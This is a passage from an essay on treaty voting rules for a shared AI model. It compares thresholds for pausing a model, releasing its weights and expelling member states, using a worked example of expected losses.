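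Members can also delegate emergency powers to one person and review the decision later. Buchanan and Tullock accept that a dictator is the most efficient decision-maker if one counts only the time and effort of deciding, but see no sense in giving important powers to someone whose decisions might do harm. A time limit reduces that risk. For example, a safety director could pause a model for 72 hours, after which it would restart unless five of nine members confirmed the pause. The treaty would have to forbid a second pause on the same evidence, or the director could keep renewing it indefinitely.

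Under such a rule, users lose protection first, because the service stops before anyone hears their objections. Unpopular members face the greatest danger if the director can cut off a single country. If the director can only pause the model for everyone, the power is harder to abuse, since the director's supporters lose the service too. This follows from Buchanan and Tullock's more general point that people can accept lower thresholds when decisions must apply to all alike. Lutnick's order of June 2026, by contrast, covered only foreigners.

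The fourth device is to continue a member's access until the others vote to end it. The World Trade Organization uses a strong version of this default for rulings in trade disputes. According to Forethought, a ruling takes effect unless all members agree to reject it, so the losing state can't block it. If access to a shared model worked the same way, a state would keep its service unless every member, including itself, voted to remove it.

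A default of six votes out of nine is less extreme. The state facing removal will presumably vote against it. If each of the other eight has a 0.9 probability of voting for removal, the state loses access 96% of the time. That falls to 85% if it has one ally that always supports it, 53% with two and zero with three. This rule costs the other members protection, because a state that is copying weights or planning an attack can keep using the machines while they argue. The default, like the notice period in Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg, also binds only those who respect it.

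### Stopping a model and releasing its weights

Delay is dangerous when a deployed model is faulty. If members discover that it is helping attackers break into hospitals, each day they spend debating whether to shut it down allows more harm. Shutting it down by mistake also does harm, but they can switch it back on. Delay is safer when members are deciding whether to release a model's weights, because waiting only postpones the release, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

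A simple calculation shows how much this should affect the threshold. Suppose nine members judge honestly and independently. Each supports a justified proposal 80% of the time and an unjustified one 20% of the time, and half of all proposals are justified. Failing to stop a dangerous model or releasing dangerous weights does 1,000 units of harm, while stopping a safe model or holding back safe weights does 10.

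| Votes needed, out of nine | Average loss when voting on a stop | Average loss when voting on a release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 282 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 131 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 43 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 43 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 131 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 282 | 2.8 |

The best rule requires three of nine votes to stop a model and seven of nine to release its weights. A simple majority for both would cause nearly seven times the loss on each kind of decision. Using either threshold for both would be far worse. The exact thresholds depend on invented losses and probabilities, but a gap between them remains as long as one mistake is much harder to reverse than the other.

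Members will not always judge honestly, and a low threshold for stopping lets any three of them threaten to shut down the project. The threat is more serious if restarting takes seven votes, because the same three can then keep the model off indefinitely. They would need two more members to do that if restarting took five. A vote to stop could also expire after a few days unless a majority renewed it, as the safety director's pause does.

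Expelling a member should be slow, because the other members need to establish what happened, and the accused state needs time to respond and find another supplier. If partners expel a state by mistake, they can reconnect it later, but they can't undo the harm to its hospitals in the meantime. However, if the state is stealing model weights, a year's notice would let it continue for that year.

The members can avoid much of this conflict by treating the dangerous access separately from the rest. If a member were suspected of theft, a few votes could suspend its right to run its own software near the weights. Its hospitals and tax office could keep using the finished model unless a larger majority voted to expel it.
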